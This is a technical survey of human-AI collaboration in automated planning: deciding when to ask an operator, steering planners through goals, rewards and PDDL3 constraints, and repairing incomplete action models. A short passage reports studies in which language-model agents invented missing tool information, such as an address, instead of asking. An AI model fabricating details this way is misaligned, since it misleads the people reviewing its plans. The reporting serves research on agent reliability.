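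People also have trouble spotting what a plan omits, because it lists only what the system will do. A reader who sees `deliver` may assume that the robot would never hand over a hot object, and so not notice that a cooling step is missing. The container plans above had up to 66 actions, and few operators would check each one carefully while hikers were missing. DeFault's failure explanations could direct a reader to the doubtful steps, but only those that somebody had already annotated.

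People and planners can also check each other's work. In AI-MIX, a trip-planning system in Kambhampati and Talamadupula's tutorial, people on a crowdsourcing site suggest activities and criticise one another's suggestions. The planner checks the result against a partial model and posts an alert when something is missing, such as a way to get to Manhattan. The planner is good at spotting omissions that its model covers, while the crowd can object to things the model doesn't represent.

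### Whether a question is worth asking

Asking a person takes time and interrupts whatever that person was doing. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss avoided is greater than those costs:

q(V₁ − V₀) > D + I

V₀ is the expected value of the best plan without an answer, and V₁ is the expected value if the answer arrives before the choice. The chance of getting a correct answer in time is q. D is the value lost to the delay, and I is the value lost to the interruption. If no answer comes, the system uses the plan it would have chosen anyway.

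In the delivery van example, the short road is worth 13 on an ordinary day and 5 on a market day, and the long road is always worth 12. Suppose there is a one in four chance that today is a market day.

- Without asking, the short road is worth 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 5 = 11, so the van takes the long road and V₀ = 12.
- With an answer, the van takes the short road on ordinary days and the long one on market days, so V₁ = 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 12 = 12.75.

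An answer that was certain to arrive in time would be worth 0.75. If the dispatcher replies in time 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.6, minus 0.2 for the delay and 0.1 for the interruption, so the van should ask. If the dispatcher is busy and replies only 25% of the time, asking is worth about 0.19, which is less than the 0.3 subtracted for delay and interruption, so the van should take the long road.

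When a precaution is easy, a robot may not need to ask a question even if the possible harm is serious. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a printed object is hot, a burn counts as a loss of 200, and cooling the object counts as a loss of 1 and always prevents the burn. Handing the object over without cooling it has an expected loss of 10, so without an answer the robot should cool it. Asking a worker whether the object is hot would avoid unnecessary cooling 95% of the time, which reduces the expected loss by only 0.95. If interrupting the worker counts as a larger loss than that, the robot should cool every object without asking.

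This calculation works only for a gap that someone already suspects. If nobody has thought of market days, the planner can't calculate V₁. An organisation can still use its past record to decide whether people should review plans in general. If one plan in fifty contains a mistake that costs 200, and reviewers catch half of these mistakes, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 per plan on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 2.

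### Choosing the question

When there are many known gaps, the system also has to decide which ones to ask about. *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains* (Weber, 2012) extends Goalie to ask a simulated expert yes-or-no questions. The strategy that asks the fewest questions uses DeFault's explanations of failure. A doubt scores 1/n² for each explanation it belongs to, where n is the number of conditions in that explanation. For example, a doubt that could ruin the plan by itself scores 1, and one that could ruin it only in combination with one other scores 1/4. Goalie asks about the highest-scoring doubt, updates its plan and repeats the process until it has a plan that is certain to work.

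For plan B, the doubts about the seal each score a quarter. The doubt about the empty van scores zero, so Goalie would never ask about it. If the expert says delivery doesn't need a seal, one question is enough.

The table shows how many problems Goalie solved within an hour each, with the average number of questions in brackets. The gap rate is the probability Weber used when adding annotations to the models.

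| Domain and gap rate | No questions | Selected questions | Every possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartering, 0.25 | 276 | 318 (3.7) | 321 (232.8) |
| Printer, 0.25 | 37 | 136 (2.9) | 151 (36.4) |
| Printer, 0.5 | 6 | 121 (6.0) | 151 (75.3) |

In the bartering game, asking fewer than four well-chosen questions helped almost as much as asking 233. Selective asking did less well on the printer problems, where it solved 80 at the highest gap rate, compared with 150 for asking everything. The reason is probably computing time, since an agent that has asked everything has an ordinary planning problem left, while a selective one must keep planning with the remaining gaps.

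Weber also tried choosing questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty about whether the plan would fail. In the bartering game at the lowest gap rate, this took 116 seconds on average instead of 11 and needed slightly more questions. Much of the extra time went into making new plans for hypothetical answers, and Weber found that rough, simplified plans could replace them with almost no loss.

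The simulated expert was always available and always right, and Goalie did not weigh the burden of a question against its benefit. Asking 233 questions would be much harder to justify with a real expert who might be busy or mistaken, and even four could be too many during an emergency.

### Language-model agents that ask too much or too little

Many newer agents use a large language model to choose their actions. They usually have no list of annotated gaps, so they have to recognise from a request, and from what happens next, that something is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train these models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one. It proposes an agent for retail tasks that asks a question only when it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants and to improve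 its next actions. This is close to the rule above, but it doesn't explicitly account for the person's time.

*LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user. A language model then judged the questions in trials where agents asked any. It flagged GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, for needless questions in 38% of these trials. Google's Gemini models were flagged most often for asking too little, at 31%. Across all models, the share of trials flagged for asking too little was 26% overall and 48% among failed tasks. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but harder tasks could also have led to both the poor questions and the failures.

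Those percentages exclude trials in which the agent asked nothing, so they don't measure how often agents confidently went ahead without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews other relevant tests. In one, ten language models consistently asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents that lacked information a software tool needed tended to invent it instead of asking. A person reviewing the finished plan may not catch an invented delivery address, for example, because it looks just like a real one.

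An agent that always asks would be useless, but it could score perfectly on such tests. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs each case where the agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act. This shows whether the agent can tell the two apart or just tends to ask, or stay silent, in both.

Whether anyone is free to answer matters as well. Kambhampati and Talamadupula describe work at Carnegie Mellon University on robots that can't press lift buttons and have to ask passers-by. A longer route may be better for such a robot if it passes more people willing to help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets up a similar choice for several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent must pick the cheapest supplier that can deliver by a deadline it hasn't been told. It can ask the person for the deadline, search six documents for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The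 experiment varies how often the person is available and how much a search costs. Having useful work to do in the meantime makes waiting less wasteful, so a question can be worth asking when it otherwise wouldn't be.

An agent also has to keep track of questions that haven't been answered. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of language models as long-term personal assistants, describes a Gemini agent helping to run a food business. The agent noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it on day 10, when its contact was unavailable. It had until day 22 to resolve the overlap, but it never asked again.

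## Steering the planner through goals, rewards and constraints

An operator who knows that fog covers two cells of the map can change the plan itself, the initial state or goal, the rewards, or a list of conditions that the whole plan must meet. The drones' action descriptions can stay as they are.

### Editing the plan

The most direct correction is to change the plan by hand. In the 1990s, researchers built systems for mixed-initiative planning, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Planners were very slow then, and Kambhampati and Talamadupula recall that some of the interest in these systems came from using people as a "crutch" for the search. Ferguson, Allen and Miller's *TRAINS-95* described a prototype that helped a manager solve routing problems in a simple transport setting. Its successor, TRIPS, combined speech with graphical displays. According to Kim,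 Banks and Shah's *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, both projects concentrated on language and dialogue.

NASA used a mixed-initiative planner called MAPGEN for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues) explains that the ground team had 19.5 hours to study each day's data, plan the next day and prepare the commands. When a user dragged an activity to a new time, MAPGEN kept it within the range the constraints allowed and moved any dependent activities. A "plan everything" command fitted in a near-optimal number of observations, but people rarely used it because its plans were hard to explain at the daily approval meeting and ignored preferences that nobody had encoded. Users preferred to add a few observations at a time. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in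 Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reported that MAPGEN was still in use after more than two years and had influenced the design of the system for the next rover mission.

Editing a plan requires no special notation, but the person has to know a better plan, not just what is wrong with the current one. The edit also doesn't record why it was made. If the operator moves a photograph from the fogged cell (4,2) to (4,1) and the drone later replans, the planner may move the photograph back because its model still doesn't include the fog. MAPGEN reduced this problem by keeping each new plan as close as possible to the previous one.

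### Editing the initial state or the goal

In Singh and colleagues' definition of collaborative planning, the person gives the planner a new initial state I′ and a new objective O′. The planner then computes its policy from (Π, I′, O′), where Π is still the incomplete model.

For the flooded valley, someone could delete the valley road from the problem file, and the planner would find another route. A similar edit can even stand in for a missing action. If someone adds a "road" across the estuary whose distance equals the cost of the ferry, the planner can send vans that way. The plan will list the crossing as `drive`, though, so the driver has to know to board a ferry.

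Both edits put a falsehood in the problem file, which can mislead anyone else who uses it. They also apply throughout the plan. Timed initial literals, a feature of PDDL 2.2, let a modeller specify when a fact becomes true or false, so the road could reopen at noon. But the initial state can't express a condition that depends on what the plan does, such as closing a road only to vans that have already loaded fuel.

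Goals are also quick to edit. If a vessel turns out to be friendly, the operator can drop the goal of photographing it. However, a classical goal describes only the final state, so it can't require a van to avoid a bridge on the way or a drone to take its picture from a clear cell.

### Editing the rewards

Singh and colleagues describe an interface by Kelley and colleagues (2017) that lets an operator raise or lower an agent's rewards, for instance by setting a high reward for visiting a desirable area. Kelley and colleagues did not test it in controlled experiments with people. People do seem to make this kind of request naturally. Kim and colleagues collected strategies from volunteers and managed to encode 53 of them. Thirteen of those, such as "reduce the number of refuels", changed what the planner was minimising.

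The operator has to know how a new reward or penalty compares with those already in the model. Suppose each drone action has a penalty of 1 and the operator adds a reward of 3 for entering a certain cell. Leaving the cell and returning takes two actions, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1, and with little or no discounting the best policy may be to fly back and forth. To give the reward only once, the model needs a variable that records whether the drone has already entered the cell.

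Rewarding an agent for doing things in a particular order causes the same difficulty. An MDP rewards single steps, so it can reward visiting the lighthouse before the harbour only if the state records whether the agent has visited the lighthouse.

Rewards can account for the fog because they can depend on the action taken. The operator can subtract the expected loss of 10 points from the reward for photographing in the two fogged cells. Subtracting 10 for entering those cells would wrongly penalise a drone that was only passing through.

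### Adding constraints on the whole plan

A constraint is a condition on the sequence of states that a plan passes through. For example, a volunteer in Kim and colleagues' study wanted planes to visit each city at most once. The volunteer did not have to say which plane should go where, because the planner could compute that.

| What the person changes | What the person must know | Speed | What the change cannot express |
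|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A better plan that works | Quick for one action, slow for a long plan | The reason for the change |
| Initial state | Which facts the actions depend on | Often one line | Conditions that depend on the plan |
| Goal | Which final results matter | Often one line | What happens on the way |
| Rewards | How the new number compares with the others | One number, but perhaps several attempts | History that the state does not record |
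| Constraints | What a good plan must include or avoid | Minutes, for someone who knows the notation | New actions, or facts that the model has no variables for |

The estimate that encoding takes minutes comes from researchers who already knew the notation. Kim and colleagues took about three minutes to encode each strategy by hand, and Singh and colleagues took about half an hour to encode each participant's answers to six tasks.

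Constraints select from the plans that the model already allows. They can make the planner take a safer route or include an extra stop, but they can't help when the only good plan uses a ferry that isn't in the model.

### Whether to leave the model alone

Leaving the model unchanged spares hurried operators from editing action definitions. It also lets Singh and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, which makes it easier to design a way for people to interact with the planner.

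A constraint the planner must obey has a further advantage: it only rules plans out, so every remaining plan was already valid in the original model. A mistake in the constraint can waste time or leave no plan, but it can't make an impossible action look possible, whereas a mistake in an action's effects can do so in every plan that uses the action.

The main objection is that someone has to restate the workaround whenever the situation changes. If the fog is over different cells tomorrow, today's constraint will forbid photographs from two clear cells and allow them from foggy ones. A workaround can also hide the fault, because once the constrained plans succeed, execution monitoring finds no mismatch, and the people who maintain the model may never learn that it doesn't represent fog.

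PDDL3, the version of the planning notation that introduced these constraints, partly addresses the first objection. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) allows constraints in the domain file as well as the problem file, so safety rules and operating procedures can apply to every problem. But the constraints can use only variables already in the model. Fifteen of Kim and colleagues' 53 encoded strategies needed new variables, which meant changing the domain file after all. For example, limiting how often satellites calibrate their instruments required a counter.

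Constraints therefore suit temporary conditions that the model can already describe, such as fog in known cells this afternoon. A constraint is also a useful stopgap for a recurring fault, provided someone reports the fault to whoever maintains the model.

### Temporal logic and its PDDL 3 forms

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds two basic operators to "not" and "and". The formula ○φ means that φ holds in the next state, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ becomes true. Two common operators follow from these:

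- F φ, or "at some time φ", is short for true U φ.
- G φ, or "always φ", is short for ¬F ¬φ.

A no-fly zone is then written as G ¬(the drone is in the zone). LTL originally described processes that run forever, so planners often use LTLf, a variant for sequences that end.

PDDL 3 has named forms for some common formulas. The meanings below follow *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019). Other PDDL 3 forms set deadlines or time windows.

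| PDDL 3 form | LTLf formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | G φ | φ holds in every state. |
| `(sometime φ)` | F φ | φ holds in at least one state. |
| `(at end φ)` | F(φ ∧ ¬○true) | φ holds in the last state. |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | G(φ → (G φ ∨ (φ U G ¬φ))) | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch. |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | G(φ → F ψ) | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later. |
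| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | ¬(¬ψ U φ) | φ holds only if ψ held in an earlier state. |

The names can mislead. In `sometime-before`, the condition written second has to happen first. A plan also satisfies `sometime-after` if φ never holds at all. Singh and colleagues encoded the instruction "Move UAV1 to cell 4,3 and take picture of T1" as follows:

```
(sometime-after (agentloc uav1 v4 v3) (have-photo t1 uav1))
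```

A plan in which UAV1 never enters cell (4,3) satisfies this constraint. The encoding would also need `(sometime (agentloc uav1 v4 v3))` to require the visit.

Gerevini and Long also limited the notation to keep it simple. Constraints can describe states but not actions, and temporal operators can't be nested.

### A constraint for the fog

The operator wants to say "do not photograph the vessel from a fogged cell". Photographing is an action, so a PDDL 3 constraint can't mention it directly. The model does have the fact `have-photo`, which becomes true when the drone takes the picture and stays true afterwards. Let FOG stand for "UAV1 is in (4,2) or (5,2)", which the operator can write using the location facts already in the model. A first attempt might be:

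```
(always (not (and (have-photo t1 uav1) FOG)))
```

This forbids the drone from being in a fogged cell while it holds the photograph. It prevents the drone from taking the picture there, because the next state would contain both facts. But it also stops a drone that took its picture in a clear cell from crossing fog to reach an asset, even though flying through fog doesn't harm the picture.

The next version requires the drone to have held the photograph in a clear cell before it is ever in fog with it:

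```
(sometime-before (and (have-photo t1 uav1) FOG)
                 (and (have-photo t1 uav1) (not FOG)))
```

If the drone takes the picture in fog, the first state with a photograph is foggy, and no earlier state can satisfy the second condition. If it takes the picture in clear air, that state satisfies the second condition, and the drone can then fly anywhere. The table compares these constraints with a cruder one that bars the drone from the fogged cells altogether.

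| Route | Never in fog | Never in fog with the photograph | Photograph in clear air first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from the fog | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cross the fog, then photograph from a clear cell | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Photograph from a clear cell, then cross the fog | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The better constraint needs one extra variable, which records whether the drone has ever held the photograph in clear air. The software that processes the constraint can add this variable, so the operator doesn't have to.

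This encoding works only if the drone starts without the photo and never loses it. If the drone could delete its photo and take another in fog, the record of the first would make the second acceptable. A more general solution is for `take-photo` to record the cell in a new fact, such as `(photo-from t1 v4 v2)`. A simple `always` constraint could then forbid photos from fogged cells, but adding the fact means editing the action.

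### From a constraint to a finite-state machine

A planner has to check a constraint while it is still building the plan. One common method turns the constraint into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them according to what happens in the plan. The machine for the better fog constraint has three states:

- It starts in "waiting" and stays there while the drone has no photograph.
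- It moves to "clear" if the drone has the photograph in a clear cell, and then stays there.
- It moves from "waiting" to "broken" if the drone has the photograph in fog, and then stays there.

The planner searches over pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the original problem and q is a state of the machine. Each action updates both. A plan is acceptable if it reaches the goal and the machine ends in "waiting" or "clear".

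Suppose two plans both bring the drone to (4,2) with the photograph, but only one took the picture there. Both reach the same state s in the original problem, but in the combined problem they reach different states, (s, broken) and (s, clear), so the planner can reject (s, broken) and continue from (s, clear).

Each added machine can multiply the number of state combinations. With n original states and machines of m₁, m₂, …, m_k states, the combined problem has up to n × m₁ × m₂ × … × m_k combinations. Ten `sometime` constraints, each with a two-state machine, can therefore multiply the original number of states by 1,024. The planner won't necessarily visit all of them, and it can discard any in which a compulsory constraint is permanently broken.

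*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) explains that the machine for even a single LTLf formula can be exponentially larger than the formula. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner needs a deterministic machine, which can be doubly exponential in size. The paper recommends formulas about the past, such as "the passenger has always paid the fare before boarding". A planner can check these against the history so far without considering every possible future, and the paper's translation into an ordinary planning problem grows only polynomially. This helps when a requirement is easy to state in terms of the past, since converting an existing LTLf formula can take an enormous amount of computation.

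Many systems write the machine into the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) describes a version in which a special action updates the machine between ordinary actions. According to *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), such update actions interfere with robot planners that alternate between choosing actions and sampling physical details for them.

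*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) instead adds facts that track each constraint. For the fog, the paper's first method would make `take-photo` set a fact, say `seen-clear-photo`, if the drone is in a clear cell. It would also add `seen-clear-photo` as a precondition to any action that could leave the drone in fog with the photograph. An `always` constraint doesn't need a tracking fact, because the planner can check it one state at a time.

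Mantenoglou and colleagues compared their two methods with an older one, TCORE, which first makes a separate copy of each action for every valid combination of objects. TCORE's translated problems had about 21,000 actions on average, against seven or eight for the new methods. Yet the same planner solved 245 of the 280 test problems with TCORE, and 238 and 246 with the new methods. TCORE did best on another set of problems with hundreds of constraints. The new methods add conditions to every general action that a constraint might affect, while TCORE changes only the specific copies involved.

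### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold in every accepted plan. A soft constraint, or preference, adds a penalty if the plan breaks it. Kim and colleagues write the planner's task as minimising

Σ c(aᵢ) + Σ λ(p)

The first sum adds the cost c of every action in the plan. The second adds the penalty λ of every preference p that the plan breaks.

Kim and colleagues used soft constraints because a hard one based on poor advice could leave the planner with no solution. If fog covered every cell from which a drone could see the vessel, a hard fog constraint would make the mission impossible. With a soft one, the planner would incur a penalty but still send the drone to try to photograph the vessel.

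In the fog task, the penalty for photographing in fog should equal the expected value lost by doing so. If a photograph is worth 20 points and succeeds with probability p, the penalty is 20(1 − p), or 10 at the 50% chance Singh and colleagues assume. The planner then chooses between the fog and a detour just as it would if its model included the fog.

With a penalty of 3, the planner would photograph from the fog even when a clear cell was only four actions away, losing 6 points. A penalty of 50 would make it take a 49-action detour to avoid an expected loss of 10. A hard constraint is like an infinite penalty, which is too strict for fog but reasonable for a no-fly zone near a runway. An operator told only that photographs are "unlikely" to succeed in fog can't calculate the exact penalty, but any value that leads to the right choice between the available routes is good enough.

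Hard constraints can also shorten the search, because the planner can abandon a partial plan as soon as it breaks one in a way that later steps can't fix. It can't do this with a soft constraint, since a plan that breaks one may still be the best overall. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, adding participants' preferences raised the average planning time from 0.24 seconds to 318 seconds. The time depended heavily on the wording. A request for each of two drones to photograph a particular target took 1.11 seconds to plan, while a request for one drone to photograph both took 184.8 seconds. The researchers attributed the delays to the planner rather than to the participants' answers.

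Planners that can only minimise action costs can still handle preferences. For each preference, Percassi and Gerevini add two actions, and the planner must use one of them at the end of the plan. "Collect" has zero cost but is available only if the plan satisfied the preference, while "forgo" has a cost equal to the penalty.

PDDL 3 records only whether a plan broke a preference, not how badly. Under a preference that a drone should stay out of fog, a minute in fog incurs the same penalty as an hour. The penalty also depends on whether a preference covers a whole group or each member separately, as Gerevini and Long show with a preference that every tourist should visit Paris. A single preference for the group incurs one penalty however many tourists miss the city, while separate preferences incur one for each tourist who does. If an operator wrote a single fog preference for three vessels,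 the planner would incur a 10-point penalty for the first foggy photograph and none for the other two, so taking those from clear cells would not reduce the penalty.

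## Repairing the planner's description of its actions

Someone has to change the action descriptions to add a missing ferry to the model or make `drive` use fuel, because a constraint on the plan can't do either. Planning researchers call changing the model this way model repair, which Bercher and colleagues define as refining a given model until it satisfies a set of constraints.

A constraint in this sense applies to the model, not to one plan. It can require that a given problem have a solution, that a given plan work or that another plan fail. It could also require that no truck be in two places at once. A planner can enforce that rule by discarding plans that break it, whereas a repair would change the actions so that no plan could. In 2025, Bercher and colleagues knew of no method for this kind of repair.

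Model acquisition, or learning a model from nothing, starts with an empty file or one that doesn't yet describe what the actions do. It often takes a lot of data, such as records of many past plans. Repair usually starts with a model that already solves some problems, so it can work with much less data. The two overlap, because an empty model is also an incomplete one, and Bercher and colleagues treat learning as a special case of repair.

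Repair methods differ mainly in what they ask of the person.

| What the person supplies | What the method looks for |
|---|---|
| A problem with no solution | Missing facts in the initial state, or missing effects |
| A plan that should work | Preconditions and effects that wrongly block it |
| A plan that failed | Preconditions and effects that wrongly allow it |
| Demonstrations of the job | Predicates that the model lacks altogether |

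### Starting from an unsolvable problem

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) formally defines an "excuse" for a planner's failure to find a plan as a change to the initial state. Its algorithm turns the search for an excuse into another planning problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. The algorithm doesn't change the descriptions of actions, so it can't help when the fault is in them.

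*A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot bartender. The modeller has forgotten to specify that the action `clean-shot` makes a glass clean, so the planner can't solve any order that requires reusing a glass. Adding a clean glass to the initial state doesn't help, because the glass gets dirty after the first drink.

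The method rewrites the problem so that the planner can repair actions while it plans. After applying an action, the planner may attach a missing effect to it, then closes the action and moves on. It can attach new effects only the first time it uses an action. The finished plan reaches the goal and lists the repairs, such as "`clean-shot` makes the glass clean".

The easiest way to make almost any problem solvable is to declare that some action achieves the goal. Gragera and colleagues discourage this with penalties, which they set by experiment. The first repair to an action usually carries a penalty of 30, a second repair to the same action carries 250, and adding a goal fact adds another 150.

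The tests covered seven domains and deleted one to four effects at a time, with each deletion leaving the problem unsolvable. With a 30-minute limit, a planner that had to find an optimal repair solved 153 of 278 problems, while one that was allowed to return a suboptimal repair solved 249.

Precision is the share of proposed repairs that are correct. Gragera and colleagues averaged it for each combination of domain and number of deleted effects. With the planner that finds optimal repairs, average precision was above 0.75 in 16 of 27 combinations. When a repair counted as correct if it added the right fact, even to the wrong action, the number rose to 23. With the faster planner, the figures were 9 and 19 of 28. The method therefore often identifies the missing fact but not the action it belongs to.

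The method did worst on a mining domain where every problem had a single goal fact. The random deletions usually broke the action that produced this fact, and the smallest repair was to add the fact to some action and ignore the other errors. With two or more deleted effects, precision was 0.10. Gragera and colleagues warn that repairs based on one problem may not suit others.

### Starting from a plan that should work

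A person who knows a plan that works can give a repair method much more information. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) compares such a plan to a programmer's test case. If the plan doesn't work under the model, the method looks for the smallest set of changes to the model that would make it work. The changes can remove a precondition, add an effect or stop an action from deleting a fact. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, the method could remove every precondition and add the whole goal to the last action's effects.

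Suppose a depot's staff regularly carry out the plan `pack`, `load`, `deliver`. In the model, `deliver` requires the parcel to have a label, but no action adds one and the parcel starts without one. The model therefore rejects the plan at its last step. Three single changes would fix this:

- Remove the precondition from `deliver`, so that a parcel can go out without a label.
- Make the label an effect of `pack`, so that the packers attach it.
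- Make the label an effect of `load`, so that the driver attaches it.

Lin and colleagues call such a list a conflict, meaning that any successful repair must include at least one change from it. All three repairs are the same size and the plan gives no reason to prefer one, so someone who knows the depot has to choose.

Now suppose customers can also pick up parcels. The plan is `pack`, `collect`, and the model requires a label for `collect` as well. This plan produces a second conflict, in which the possible changes are to remove the precondition from `collect` or to make the label an effect of `pack`. The repair must be a hitting set, a set containing at least one change from every conflict. The smallest one contains only the change to `pack`, because that change appears in both conflicts.

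In general, the method can't list every conflict at the start, because one error may hide another. It therefore works in a loop:

1. Find a smallest hitting set for the conflicts found so far.
2. Apply those changes to a copy of the model and run the plans.
3. If a plan still fails, find its first unmet precondition, add the resulting conflict to the collection and repeat.

At first there are no conflicts, so the method tests the unchanged model. When every plan works, the current set of changes is the answer. No smaller set could work, because it would miss at least one conflict.

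The method needs an extra rule for actions that require a fact to be false. For example, if `gift-wrap` requires a parcel without a label, making `pack` attach labels would break any plan that packs a parcel and then gift-wraps it. The method then records a conditional conflict, meaning that if it changes `pack` in this way, it must also make at least one change from a second list.

Lin and colleagues put errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the actions in 38 benchmark domains. This gave 5,460 pairs of a flawed domain and a plan. The method repaired all but one in half a second or less, and the other took over a second. About 73% of its changes corrected one of the inserted errors. In 243 further tests where each flawed domain came with a set of plans, the figure was 76%.

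So about a quarter of the changes altered something that had been right. Lin and colleagues don't treat these percentages as a measure of quality, because a real modeller doesn't know where the errors are and can only judge whether a suggestion seems reasonable. That is a fair point about how people would use the tool, but a modeller who accepts every suggestion will add new mistakes.

### How hard repair is

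Making an unsolvable problem solvable is PSPACE-complete when no plan is given, as Göbelbecker and colleagues showed for changes to the initial state. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete. If a plan is given, the problem is NP-complete in the basic case, where actions refer to particular objects and the question is whether a given number of changes is enough.

The difference comes from how hard it is to check a proposed repair. If the plan is already known, a program can run it one step at a time and quickly check whether it works with the repair. Without the plan, the program must first find one, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

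Repairing general actions such as `drive` is at least as hard as the basic case, but according to Bercher and colleagues, nobody has established exactly how hard. The half-second repairs show that the worst case is rare in benchmark models, at least when someone supplies a plan.

### Starting from a plan that failed

Only a plan that the model accepts but that fails when someone tries it can reveal a missing precondition. If the model lets a robot arm pick up a block with another block on top, every plan that works in reality still works in the model, so working plans can't expose the error.

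*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extended the hitting-set method to use failed plans as well as working ones. The person must identify the action that failed, although in robotics a simulator or motion planner can often do this. The repaired model must allow every action before the failure and block the one that failed.

Suppose a customer refuses a parcel that is neither sealed nor insured, and the model has predicates for both. `deliver` may require a seal, it may require insurance, or `load` may never have put the parcel in the van. Each explanation corresponds to a repair with one change. If the depot also has a record of delivering a sealed, uninsured parcel after loading it in the usual way, that plan rules out insurance and the fault in `load`. Together, the two plans leave only the seal requirement, which could not be identified from either plan alone.

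Lin and colleagues built three flawed models based on problems in robotics. In one, they removed the requirement that a block be clear before the arm handles it. The new method, using both kinds of plan, corrected every error in all three models and changed nothing else. The 2023 method, using only working plans, found no repairs for two models and fixed an average of 30% of the errors in the third.

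They also put random errors into 15 benchmark domains, making some actions too permissive and others too strict. Recall, the share of errors that a method fixes, averaged 0.44 with both working and failed plans and 0.26 with working plans alone. Adding the failed plans raised recall in 14 domains and left it unchanged in the other. Precision, the share of suggested repairs that are correct, averaged 0.67 with both kinds of plan and 0.70 with working plans alone. Adding the failed plans raised precision in five domains but lowered it in seven. The method repaired almost all the domains in under 100 seconds.

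Neither version of the method can create a predicate, so if a flood stops the van, the method can only attribute the failure to facts already in the model.

### Starting from demonstrations

Sharma and colleagues look for the missing predicate itself, using recordings of a person doing the job. They assume that the person chooses the most efficient plan that actually works. If the robot's model produces a more efficient one, the model must be missing something.

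In the printer example, the robot's model contains no reason to apply coolant, so the search adds a new predicate, perhaps labelled `pred_1`. One repair that explains the demonstration makes `pred_1` an effect of `apply_coolant` and a precondition of `deliver`. A person would recognise this predicate as "cool enough to hold". But until someone gives the predicate a meaningful name, Innes and Lascarides' objection that people can't discuss an unnamed state still applies.

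The two main tests of a repaired model are whether the teacher's plan works in it and whether that plan is optimal. A quicker test catches many bad candidates by removing one of the teacher's actions. If the goal is still reachable, the model doesn't explain why the teacher took that action. Among the models that pass, the search keeps all those with the fewest new predicates and changes, then looks for a plan that is robust across them.

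The robot still can't see the new fact, so when it plans a new task, the method treats every possible starting value of `pred_1` as equally likely. The most robust plan for the printer robot is then to cool every object, including those that are already cool.

On the rover and mining benchmarks, Sharma and colleagues gave the robot enough demonstrations, between two and six, for its new plans to succeed in every test. The result therefore shows how few demonstrations can be enough, but not how often the method works with a fixed number. On average, the plans took at most 1.25 more actions than the best possible ones.

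The search was slow when several predicates were missing. With one missing, a version that used the demonstrations to guide its changes took 0.5 to 156 seconds. With two missing from the rover model, it took up to 8,874 seconds. A version that processed one demonstration at a time cut the maximum to 1,671 seconds, but with three missing it took about seven hours. This version can also discard the line of search that leads to the correct model, because it keeps only the models that best fit the demonstrations processed so far.

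The method relies heavily on the teacher being efficient. If a worker wipes every object out of habit, the robot will wrongly conclude that delivery requires wiping. In practice, teachers may need to say which steps are optional.

### Why the smallest repair can be wrong

Preferring small repairs preserves as much as possible of what the modeller wrote, but the number of changes in a repair is not evidence of whether it is correct. Suppose that in the depot, drivers attach labels when they load parcels, and customers who collect parcels don't need labels. The correct repair then makes two changes, so that `load` adds the label and `collect` no longer requires one. The hitting-set method would instead return the single change that makes `pack` add the label.

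Both test plans would pass, but the model would now treat every packed parcel as labelled. If the depot also has an action `post` that requires a label, the planner could return the plan `pack`, `post`, and the parcel would reach the post office without an address. Before the repair, the planner would have rejected this plan. Removing a precondition carries the same risk, since it lifts the requirement from every plan that uses the action.

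A repair can also exclude good plans, as in the gift-wrapping example. Bercher and colleagues therefore suggest stating more precise requirements, such as that a repair may add solutions but not remove any. That requirement would not suit a repair that adds a missing precondition, which should rule out some plans. It can also take a lot of computation to check, because comparing the complete sets of plans before and after a repair is PSPACE-complete in general.

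Supplying more test plans, both working and failed, is a more practical safeguard. A failed attempt to post an unlabelled parcel would rule out the change to `pack`. The person choosing between repairs can also use knowledge missing from the tests, such as what a label is for. The hitting-set method ignores the names of actions and predicates, so it would give the same answer if someone replaced "label" with "x17".

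### Repair by language models

Language models can use names to guess what is missing from an action's description. For example, if `clean-shot` has no effect that makes the glass clean, a model can suggest adding one without any test plan.

Early systems needed a lot of expert help. In 2023, Guan and colleagues had a language model write PDDL actions from descriptions in ordinary language, and an expert correct the results. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) cites their report that the expert took 59 iterations to fix the errors in one domain. It also objects that a single expert may interpret an ambiguous description differently from the user.

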